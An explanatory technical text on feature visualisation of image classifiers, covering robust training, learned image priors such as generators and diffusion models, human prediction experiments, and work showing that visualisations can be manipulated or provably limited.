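The two networks that Engstrom and colleagues compare on Restricted ImageNet are well matched. Both are ResNet-50s, so they have the same strides and pooling layers, and both were trained for the same number of epochs with the same learning rates. Engstrom and colleagues do not state the image size, but they used the same visualisation procedure for both networks. Santurkar and colleagues, the same six researchers, used 224×224 images with this architecture and dataset.

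The two versions differ in their training and give very different pictures, so neither a large input nor repeated downsampling is enough by itself to make the pictures unrecognisable. Both can still contribute when ordinary training leaves the weights rough. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues likewise found that stronger adversarial training weakened the link between input size and vulnerability.

The robust network's gradient still passes backwards through every strided and max-pooling layer, which produces a checkerboard pattern. The network's filters may cancel more of this pattern, because any checkerboard left over makes the input gradient longer and adversarial training penalises that length, but this is a conjecture. Engstrom and colleagues judged the pictures by eye without measuring their spectra, so a weak checkerboard may remain.

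Applying the result to Inception v3 also requires some extrapolation from ResNet-50. Both networks halve their grids five times, but ResNet-50's first filter is 7 pixels wide and covers the pixels more evenly than Inception v3's 3-pixel filter.

### Why robust gradients look like images

A penalty on the gradient's length does not favour realistic directions over unrealistic ones, so it does not fully explain the improvement. The leading explanation, from *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023), treats realistic images as a thin curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. For example, turning a pepper slightly in a photograph keeps the image on this surface, while adding a little static moves it off.

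At each photograph, the gradient splits into a part along the surface and a part at right angles to it:

‖∇f‖² = ‖∇f_on‖² + ‖∇f_off‖².

If small random noise with variance σ² is added to every pixel, the mean squared change in the output f is σ²‖∇f‖². The part of the noise that leaves the surface contributes σ²‖∇f_off‖². Suppose, for illustration, that the gradient's squared length is 1 along the surface and 9 off it. Then unrealistic directions account for 90% of both the response to noise and the gradient's squared length. If training lowers the 9 to 0.25, both shares fall to 20%.

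Srinivas and colleagues prove that these two shares are always equal for very small noise. The proof alone does not explain why adversarial training lowers them. They hypothesise that training mainly removes sensitivity off the surface, because this sensitivity does not help accuracy on photographs and removing it barely raises the ordinary loss. Reducing sensitivity along the surface would raise that loss more, because the classifier needs some of it to tell real photographs of different classes apart. They support this hypothesis with experiments.

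The argument holds exactly for a linear classifier with weight decay, because its trained weights are a weighted sum of the training images. A pixel that is black in every digit therefore gets a weight of zero.

#### Tests of the account

Srinivas and colleagues estimated the surface by training an autoencoder, a network that compresses each CIFAR-10 image into 128 numbers and reconstructs it. They altered photographs either along the estimated surface or at right angles to it and recorded how much the output of a ResNet-18 changed. With little or no robust training, the networks responded more strongly to changes off the surface than to changes along it. As robust training became stronger, the response off the surface fell steadily, while the response along it stayed roughly constant. Even stronger training reduced both responses, and accuracy dropped sharply.

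Srinivas and colleagues also tested whether the gradients looked more like images. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, can estimate ∇log p(x | y), the direction in which an image becomes more likely for its class. They compared this direction with each network's input gradient, using a measure of visual similarity based on AlexNet's activations. As robust training got stronger, the similarity rose and then fell on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64×64. On full-size ImageNet, it rose throughout the range they tested.

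These results fit the account, but both measurements are approximate. An autoencoder that compresses an image to 128 numbers probably loses much of its fine detail, so the "off-surface" changes may include realistic detail as well as static. The diffusion model in the full-size ImageNet test worked on images shrunk to 64×64, so it could not show what a realistic gradient looks like at finer scales.

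#### What even a perfect classifier would leave out

The same theory implies a limit on the pictures. For a classifier that knew the true probabilities, the gradient would be

∇log p(y | x) = ∇log p(x | y) − Σ p(j | x) ∇log p(x | j),

where the sum runs over all classes j. If the background has nothing to do with the class, it contributes the same amount to every term. The probabilities add up to 1, so this contribution cancels and the gradient does not improve the background at all.

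Srinivas and colleagues tested this idea on greyscale images with an MNIST digit and a letter "A" placed above or below it. The letter was the same in every image and carried no information about the digit. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and adversarial training made the difference much larger. Gradient ascent on the adversarially trained network should improve the digit and leave the letter mostly unchanged. Robust training can therefore make a picture recognisable without supplying the missing factor p(x), which also depends on the background.

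### Noise instead of attacks

If resistance to unrealistic changes is what matters, training should not need an attack. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomised smoothing, which replaces a network's output with its average over noisy copies of the image:

f̂(x) = E[f(x + noise)].

One experiment used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with added noise. For most pictures, the noise added to each value had a standard deviation of σ = 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The search started from photographs of other classes and took 300 steps, each using the gradient of the target logit averaged over 20 noisy copies. It produced images that resembled the target class, as did a search on an adversarially trained network. A search on an ordinary network produced only grain. Adding adversarial training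 to the noise-trained network made little visible difference.

Adding noise to training photographs can make a network rely less on fine patterns, because the noise makes fine detail poor evidence for a class. The noise has the same average strength at every spatial frequency, whereas a photograph's amplitude falls as 1/f. By a rough calculation, if a 224×224 photograph has a standard deviation of 0.25 per value, noise with σ = 0.5 is stronger than the photograph for all waves finer than about 20 cycles across the image.

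Averaging during the search seems less important. It leaves the gradient of a linear unit unchanged, however rough its weights are. MACO adds weaker noise during searches on ordinary networks, and this improved its realism scores only modestly. Kaur and colleagues did not test the same averaging on an ordinary network, which would have separated the effects of noisy training and noisy search.

The amount of noise also affected layout. With σ = 0.25 the search tended to scatter features of the class over the image, and with σ = 1 it tended to produce a single object, possibly because σ = 1 masks everything finer than about 10 cycles, so small fragments are no longer good evidence for the class. In the earlier experiments, suppressing fine detail only in the image had not removed repetition, so training against noise seems to change what the network responds to.

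The connection between robustness and recognisable gradients also holds in reverse. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained networks directly to have recognisable gradients and found that the networks became much harder to fool.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that robust CLIP models, like robust classifiers, have better image-generating properties. Searches for the same target features from different random starts recovered images with the same content, although some were mirrored.

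### Accuracy and remaining faults

Robust training usually lowers accuracy, and the drop is much larger on ImageNet than on MNIST. The table's MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures come from Tsipras and colleagues, and the others come from Engstrom and colleagues. The attack length ε is the same in training and testing.

| Dataset | ε | Unaltered images, ordinary | Unaltered images, robust | Under attack, ordinary | Under attack, robust |
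|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 56.4% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.31 | 92.2% | 88.4% | 8.8% | 68.7% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 3 | 98.0% | 92.4% | 4.7% | 81.9% |
| ImageNet | 3 | 76.1% | 57.9% | 0.1% | 35.2% |

Tsipras and colleagues explain the loss of accuracy with an artificial task. One feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and many others are almost pure noise but lean slightly towards the label. Suppose there are 10,000 of these weak features, with an average lean of 0.03 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. Their mean then has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a classifier that uses its sign is right 99.9% of the time. But an attack that shifts every weak feature by 0.06 reverses the lean, and the classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A robust classifier has to rely on the strong feature and accept 95% accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove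 that on this task any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under such an attack.

Training against smaller input changes may avoid much of the loss of accuracy. *MAGIC* (2022), a method for generating images guided by masks, uses a "quasi-robust" classifier trained this way, which keeps a high accuracy and can still generate images.

Images from robust networks still have some of the familiar faults. Kaur and colleagues note that their pictures often lack overall coherence, and one for "solar dish" contains several overlapping dishes. This fits the earlier explanation of repeated parts, because ResNet-50 still averages over its final grid. A robust network can also learn a misleading cue. Santurkar and colleagues trained one to tell horses from zebras, using attacks that could change each pixel value only by a limited amount, and it appeared to associate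 "horse" with blue sky. Maximising the "horse" score then failed to turn zebras into convincing horses.

A robust network's pictures also describe only that network. Its weights differ from those of the ordinary version, and it misclassifies many more ImageNet photographs. Ilyas and colleagues showed that faint patterns can help a network classify real photographs, and adversarial training discourages the use of these patterns. Visualising a robust copy of Inception v3 could therefore miss part of the reason the ordinary version classifies a photograph as a bell pepper.

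## Learned image models and what a realistic picture proves

Visualising a robust copy of a network gives clearer pictures, but of a different network. A learned prior is a separate model of realistic images, trained on photographs, that steers or restricts the search while leaving the original network unchanged. It can supply the factor p(x) that a classifier lacks, but a realistic detail may then come from the prior rather than from the unit under study.

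### Searching a generator's code

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, adjusted the input of an image generator instead of adjusting pixels. A generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. Theirs could rebuild a photograph from the 4,096 activations that the photograph produces in fc6, a fully connected layer of CaffeNet. Its training rewarded pictures that matched the original pixels, produced similar activations inside CaffeNet and fooled a discriminator trained to tell them from real photographs.

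With G for the trained generator and y for the code, the search looks for

y* = argmax [a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖],

with λ = 0.005. Each step works as follows:

1. The generator turns the current code into an image.
2. The classifier computes the activation of the target unit.
3. Backpropagation carries the gradient back through the classifier to the pixels, and then through the generator to the code.
4. The program changes the code a little in that direction and clips each value to a range measured on real photographs.

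The generator acts as a preconditioner learned from photographs. Let g be the pixel gradient and J the matrix that lists how much each pixel value changes with each code value. A step on the code is ηJᵀg, which changes the image by about ηJJᵀg. This has the same form as the colour correction Cg but is far more restrictive. CaffeNet's input has 154,587 values, and at any point the generator can move the image in at most 4,096 independent directions, or 2.6% of the total. Frequency weights only slow the growth of fine patterns, whereas a generator cannot produce most images at all, including nearly all static.

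The pictures had realistic colours and often showed a single coherent object, such as a table lamp with its shade and base. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated its neuron and how recognisable it was, which again shows that realism must come from something other than the activation. They also chose the settings that gave the best-looking pictures, so the published examples are not typical of what other settings produce.

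Generators that took codes from CaffeNet's convolutional layers produced highly repeated fragments, while those that took codes from fully connected layers produced a coherent layout. A value in a convolutional layer describes one small area, whereas a value in fc6, a fully connected layer, depends on the whole image. A search over convolutional values therefore has to tune each area separately, and no single value fixes whether the picture contains one robin or four. Convolutional codes also have more values, which may make the search harder. The classifier was the same in each case, so part of the repetition depends on what the search can adjust.

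### Sampling instead of maximising

The generator search tended to produce the same picture from different random starts. For the class "cardoon" (a plant related to the artichoke), it kept producing a close-up of one plant against a green background. Such pictures resembled the nine training photographs that activated the unit most, but did not show the variety within the class.

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, addressed this by drawing samples from p(x | y). Their update has the three terms described earlier, one for realism, one for the class and one for random noise. To estimate the realism term they used a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove random noise from its input. If R(x) is its output and σ² the variance of the noise, then for small σ

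∂log p(x)/∂x ≈ (R(x) − x)/σ².

For example, suppose x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so the exact value of ∂log p(x)/∂x is −x. With noise of variance 0.01, the best guess at the clean value is x/1.01. For x = 2, the formula gives (1.9802 − 2)/0.01 = −1.98, close to the exact −2. The denoiser moves an unlikely value towards likelier ones, and its correction divided by the noise variance approximates the slope of log p(x).

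This worked poorly on pixels. The autoencoder modelled photographs badly, and the samples changed slowly. A separate autoencoder for the fc6 code did little better. The version that worked treated the generator and CaffeNet together as the autoencoder. The generator produces a picture from a code, and CaffeNet computes the fc6 activations of that picture. The difference between those activations and the original code gives the realism term. The samples for one class then varied in viewpoint and composition, and many looked nearly photographic.

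The generator also worked with other classifiers. When Nguyen and colleagues attached a network trained to recognise places, the generator drew alleys and hotel rooms, although it had not been trained on those classes. A learned prior makes fooling images rarer but does not rule them out. With a caption-writing network attached instead, some of the generator's pictures were unrecognisable but still produced high-scoring captions.

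### Diffusion models and a soft constraint

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a diffusion model, which removes noise step by step, as the prior. They ask for a whole distribution of images q that stays as close as possible to the natural-image distribution p while reaching a required average activation m:

minimise KL(q‖p) subject to E_q[a(x)] ≥ m.

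KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Adding the constraint with a multiplier β and setting the derivative with respect to q(x) to zero gives log(q(x)/p(x)) = βa(x) + constant, and therefore

q(x) = p(x) e^(βa(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each image keeps its natural likelihood, multiplied by a factor that grows with the activation. If a(x) is the log-probability of a class and β = 1, this is exactly Bayes' rule for p(x | y). A very large β brings back plain maximisation.

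The constraint is soft because it applies to the average activation. A hard constraint would keep only images above a threshold, as a search for a unit's top photographs does. Zhou and colleagues prove that, at the same average activation, the soft version is never further from p in KL divergence than the hard one. They also show that a small change in a hard threshold can change the selected images abruptly.

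EnergyDPS steers ordinary image generation toward images that activate the unit. At each step, the diffusion model predicts the finished image from the current noisy one. The sampler computes the unit's activation on that prediction, takes its gradient with respect to the noisy image, and adds a multiple of the gradient to the usual denoising step. This doesn't require further training of the diffusion model, but it is slower and uses more memory than searches such as MACO.

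Other diffusion methods, such as DiffExplainer and DEXTER, search for a text prompt that generates pictures which activate the target. Zhou and colleagues object that a prompt can only steer the picture towards things that words describe, while a hidden unit may respond to a pattern with no name. They compared three methods on 100 features of DINOv3, a network trained without labels, where each feature is one output of a sparse autoencoder variant. Before the comparison, they tuned each method to reach roughly the same activation.

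| | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 16.5 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| QualiCLIP, image quality | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| NRQM, image quality | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| Clarity, human raters (1 to 4) | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| Clarity, GPT | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Clarity, Gemini | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

EnergyDPS did clearly better on QualiCLIP and in the ratings, but about the same as DiffExplainer on NRQM. For the ratings, four people and two AI models looked at sets of four pictures without knowing which method had made them, described what the pictures shared, and scored how clear the shared concept was. A clear concept can still be the wrong one, and none of these measures tests whether a rater could predict what else activates the feature.

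### Matching the activations of photographs

VITAL, a method by Görgün and colleagues, uses no generator. Its reference for realism is the activations that real photographs produce inside the network under study. For a class it uses 50 random training photographs, and for a hidden neuron the 50 image patches that activate it most. The search adjusts the picture to match the distribution of these activations in each channel of several layers, rather than to maximise activation.

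The program compares two distributions by sorting both lists of values. Suppose a channel has four positions and its sorted values, averaged over the photographs, are 0, 0, 1 and 6. The current picture has the values 6, 5, 1 and 4.

| Position | Value in the picture | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |

The largest value gets the largest target, the second largest gets the second-largest target, and so on. The loss is the average squared difference between the values and their targets, here (0 + 16 + 1 + 16)/4 = 8.25. Gradient descent keeps the strong response at position 1 and weakens the extra copies at positions 2 and 4, which activation maximisation would have strengthened.

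Sorting discards the positions, so the loss limits how much of a feature appears but not where. Görgün and colleagues report that VITAL still has trouble with complex spatial arrangements and local details can be wrong, as in its picture of a Persian cat.

They tested whether ResNet50 and an independent CLIP model assigned the pictures to the intended class, with all 1000 classes to choose from:

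| Pictures made for ResNet50 | ResNet50 agrees | CLIP agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted Fourier search | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | | 69.1% |

DeepInversion is an earlier method that combines feature statistics with a class score. Agreement with CLIP is the fairer test, because neither method used CLIP to make the pictures. VITAL comes close to real photographs on that measure. MACO's results look surprisingly poor, given that other classifiers recognised far more of its pictures in Fel and colleagues' own tests. Those tests used different networks, but how each team ran the method may also matter.

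In a study, 58 participants described pictures in their own words. Their descriptions of VITAL's pictures were closer to the true class name than those of any other method's pictures, with a median similarity at least 0.2 higher on a scale where 1 means identical.

### Which details come from the unit?

The main objection to generators, raised by Görgün and colleagues, is that nobody can tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the generator. A two-pixel example shows how this happens. Suppose one pixel belongs to a lawn mower and the other to grass, and the generator has one code value, which brightens both equally. The unit responds only to the mower, so its pixel gradient is (1, 0). The gradient for the code value is 1, and a step on it changes the image in proportion to (1, 1). The grass brightens as much as the mower, although the unit does not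 respond to grass.

The soft constraint has the same effect even with a perfect image model. The next table uses invented shares to illustrate this. The activation is 1 for any photograph with a mower and 0 otherwise, and β is set so that an activation of 1 multiplies a photograph's weight by 100.

| Photograph | Share under p | Share under q |
|---|---|---|
| Mower on grass | 9% | 82.6% |
| Mower elsewhere | 1% | 9.2% |
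| Grass without a mower | 30% | 2.8% |
| Neither | 60% | 5.5% |

Grass appears in 39% of the images under p and in 85% under q, even though the unit ignores grass. An observer who saw only the samples could easily conclude that the unit detects it. The share of mower pictures that include grass is a better indication, because it is 90% under both distributions and would be higher under q if the unit also responded to grass. A realistic detail is therefore evidence about the unit only if it appears more often than the image model alone would lead one to expect.

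VITAL can bring in accompanying details too, because its reference photographs include backgrounds. For hidden neurons, it weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the target. When Görgün and colleagues applied this weighting to the "agaric" class, the stem disappeared and the picture showed mainly the mushroom's cap. They consider the weighted picture more faithful to what the network uses, although the unweighted one is easier for a person to recognise.

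An experiment from the diffusion work shows that a feature's activation alone determines little of a picture's content. Zhou and colleagues generated four pictures for one feature while increasing a separate reward for matching a written prompt. The feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, but the content of the pictures changed substantially.

#### Changing the network and keeping the generator

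Nguyen and colleagues tested the objection by keeping the generator fixed and changing the classifier's training data. They trained three networks, each on 1000 ordinary ImageNet classes and altered copies of those 1000 classes. The copied images were cut into quarters and reassembled in random order for one network, had their colour channels swapped for another, and were blurred for the third.

For the ordinary classes, the pictures often showed whole objects with realistic colours and sharp detail. For the altered classes, the same generator produced cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out detail. Layout, colour and sharpness therefore depend at least partly on the unit, not only on the generator.

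In another test, they took five classes whose generated pictures rarely showed a whole object in a typical view, including "school bus" and "tabby cat", and moved the typical photographs from each into a new class. A network retrained with these extra classes produced whole buses and standing cats for the new units. Only 2% of the original school bus photographs showed a typical view, so the earlier, less orderly pictures probably reflected the training data.

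These tests show that the generator does not invent everything, but they do not show where a particular detail in a picture came from, since the alterations were large and the researchers judged the results by eye. A more direct test would be to erase one detail and measure the change in activation, as Nguyen and colleagues did when they removed repeated elements from fooling images by hand. For example, if replacing the grass in a lawn mower picture with concrete leaves the "lawn mower" score unchanged, the grass came from the prior.

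The generator also favours some networks over others. It gave its best pictures for CaffeNet, the network whose activations it had learned to invert, and worse ones for GoogLeNet and worse still for ResNet-50. A blurry picture for ResNet-50 may say more about the match between generator and network than about the unit. (Greater depth might also make the gradient less useful, as Nguyen and colleagues point out.)

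### Causes and correlates

Olah and colleagues argue in *Feature Visualization* that optimisation separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. The photographs that most activate a "lawn mower" unit nearly all contain grass, so they cannot show whether the unit responds to the grass. Optimisation changes a pixel because the change raises the activation. Nguyen and colleagues make the same argument with the same example. If a picture generated from scratch for the unit contains grass, they argue, one can be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to grass.

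This argument is strongest for plain gradient ascent. If the grass doesn't affect the unit, the gradient there is zero and no grass appears. With a generator, the step is proportional to JJᵀg, and the two-pixel example shows that grass can appear even when it doesn't affect the unit. The pictures by Nguyen and colleagues come from a generator, so their lawn mower on grass is weaker evidence than the argument suggests. When a learned prior makes pictures more realistic, it can also bring back some of the correlates that optimisation was supposed to remove.

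### Whether the pictures help people predict a network

If a visualisation explains a unit, it should help a person predict what activates it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on channels of GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw some reference images that activated a channel very strongly and others that activated it very weakly. They then saw two new photographs, one that activated the channel strongly and one that activated it weakly, and had to pick the strong one. The reference images were either real photographs or synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*.

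| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | close to 50% (chance) |
| Synthetic | 82% ± 4 |
| Real photographs | 92% ± 2 |
| A single synthetic image | 65% ± 5 |
| A single real photograph | 73% ± 4 |

The margins are two standard errors. The first three rows come from an experiment with 10 people, and the last two from one with 23. The synthetic images clearly carried information, but people made more than twice as many errors with them as with the photographs. People also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and were more confident. Experts did no better than lay participants, and people did not do significantly better on channels that the researchers had picked for their clear pictures.

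The task was deliberately easy, because the two new photographs came from the extremes of the channel's response. It also favoured photographs as references, because the new images were photographs too. Grass was therefore a useful clue even for a unit that does not respond to grass. Asking people to choose between a mower on concrete and an empty lawn would show whether they had learned what activates the unit. Borowski and colleagues did not test learned priors, so their result does not settle whether more realistic synthetic pictures would help people as much as photographs do.

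Fel and colleagues' experiment came closer to testing causes because people compared two partly covered copies of the same photograph. Zimmermann and colleagues had published the protocol in 2021, and Görgün and colleagues report that VITAL did best in their own version of it.

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) cites the human experiments, including those Zimmermann led, as evidence that visualisations provide some information but that people often struggle to make sense of them. The paper itself examines whether the pictures could misrepresent the network even when people understand them perfectly.

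### A circuit that shows the wrong picture

They built a network in which a unit responds to feathers in photographs while its visualisation shows a doughnut. The circuit takes the activation F of the existing feather unit and the activation D of a unit that responds to doughnuts. It adds a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from a gradient-ascent search. With a large constant k, the new unit A works like this:

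B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F + kE − k)

A = B + C

With k = 100 and invented activations, the results are:

| Input | D | F | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Image during a search | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The unit copies F on photographs but D during a search, so the search's gradient leads towards a picture of a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues installed such circuits throughout the last layer of GoogLeNet and could make a unit's visualisation show another unit's picture or an arbitrary image such as the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the added classifier classified 99.5% of its test images correctly.

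Their other trick needs no classifier. They added units to a ResNet-50 layer that stay at zero for every training photograph and switch on only at the higher activations that a search reaches. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and accuracy did not change.

This second trick works only if the synthetic pictures activate a unit more strongly than photographs do, and whether they do depends on the visualisation method. Görgün and colleagues compared synthetic pictures for 90 hidden neurons of ResNet50 with each neuron's 50 most activating photographs. The synthetic picture activated the neuron more strongly in about 26% of comparisons with MACO and 56% with VITAL. A prior that keeps activations within the natural range might therefore avoid switching on the silent units, and one that keeps every image photographic might get past the classifier in the doughnut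 circuit. Neither prior is a safeguard, because someone who knew the method could build a new circuit to defeat it.

A regulator auditing a network supplied by a company therefore cannot rely on visualisations alone to find out what it does. But an ordinary network contains no circuit of this kind, so the tricks are not evidence that its visualisations are misleading.

### Synthetic and natural images inside an ordinary network

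Geirhos and colleagues examined an ordinary network, GoogLeNet, using class pictures made with the method from *Feature Visualization*. At each layer, they measured how closely the ranking of activations for these pictures matched the ranking for photographs of the same class. They rescaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

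In the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity was close to 0, meaning that a synthetic cat picture was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of flowers or pizzas are. The similarity rose only in the last third. The paper concludes that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

The measurement better supports the narrower claim that the pictures reach a high class score through different activations in the earlier layers than photographs do. The excess fine detail and unusual colours probably explain some of this difference. Geirhos and colleagues accept that low-level features may differ, but they expect agreement in the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects. A defender of the pictures could reply that photographs of cats also share sofas and carpets, so a picture without them should look less similar. Rescaling against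 other classes would not correct for this, because it removes only the background that all classes share.

A learned prior would probably do better on this test, but a high similarity would prove little by itself, because an ordinary photograph of a cat, chosen without looking at the network, would score about 1. The test can show that a picture is unlike natural input to the network, but not which details of a natural-looking picture matter to the unit. Geirhos and colleagues describe it as a necessary but not sufficient condition for trusting a method.

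### What a maximum reveals about an unknown function

They also prove a limit on any method based on activation maximisation. They treat a unit as a function f that takes d input values between 0 and 1 and returns an activation between 0 and 1. They assume a perfect search, which finds the inputs with the highest and lowest activations and reports both activations. A user then tries to predict f(x) for other inputs.

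A user who ignores the pictures and guesses the midpoint between the lowest and highest activation is wrong by at most half the range. By the theorem, no rule for reading the pictures can guarantee a smaller error. For every function there is another of the same type, with the same visualisation, on which the rule is wrong by at least half the range for some input. This holds for neural networks, including trained ones, and for functions made of linear pieces. By a related theorem, the pictures cannot even guarantee a correct answer to whether the activation f(x) for an input x is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

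A function of two inputs shows why. Let f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the inputs range from 0 to 1 and the weights are positive and sum to 1. The maximum is always 1, at (1, 1), and the minimum is always 0, at (0, 0), but f(1, 0) is w₁, which could be 0.9 or 0.1. The black-and-white picture from the linear digit classifier likewise didn't show the size of the weights. Simple guarantees require strong assumptions, for example that f is a straight line in a single input or, for the question about maximum and minimum, that f is known to change very slowly.

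The theorem concerns the worst case over all inputs and all functions of a type, so it does not predict how often a person will be wrong about photographs and a network trained on photographs. The participants who chose correctly 82% of the time had knowledge that the theorem leaves out, such as what animals and objects look like and which patterns tend to occur together. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer a unit's top photographs, because they too show only where the activation is high. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses, but not to confirm them. They also recommend combining visualisations with examples from a dataset, although an adversary can manipulate those too.

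Sampling from a distribution avoids part of the limit in principle. Solving the soft-constraint formula for the activation gives

a(x) = (1/β) log(q(x)/p(x)) + constant,

so anyone who knew both distributions exactly could recover the activation of every image that p allows, up to a constant. Four sample pictures come nowhere near that. They show what is common under q, and a viewer still has to know what is common under p to tell what the unit contributed. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a further gap, which is that a natural-image prior can miss evidence that matters to the network but does not look natural. The faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found to be useful for classification could be evidence of this kind, and a picture that looks entirely realistic might never show them.
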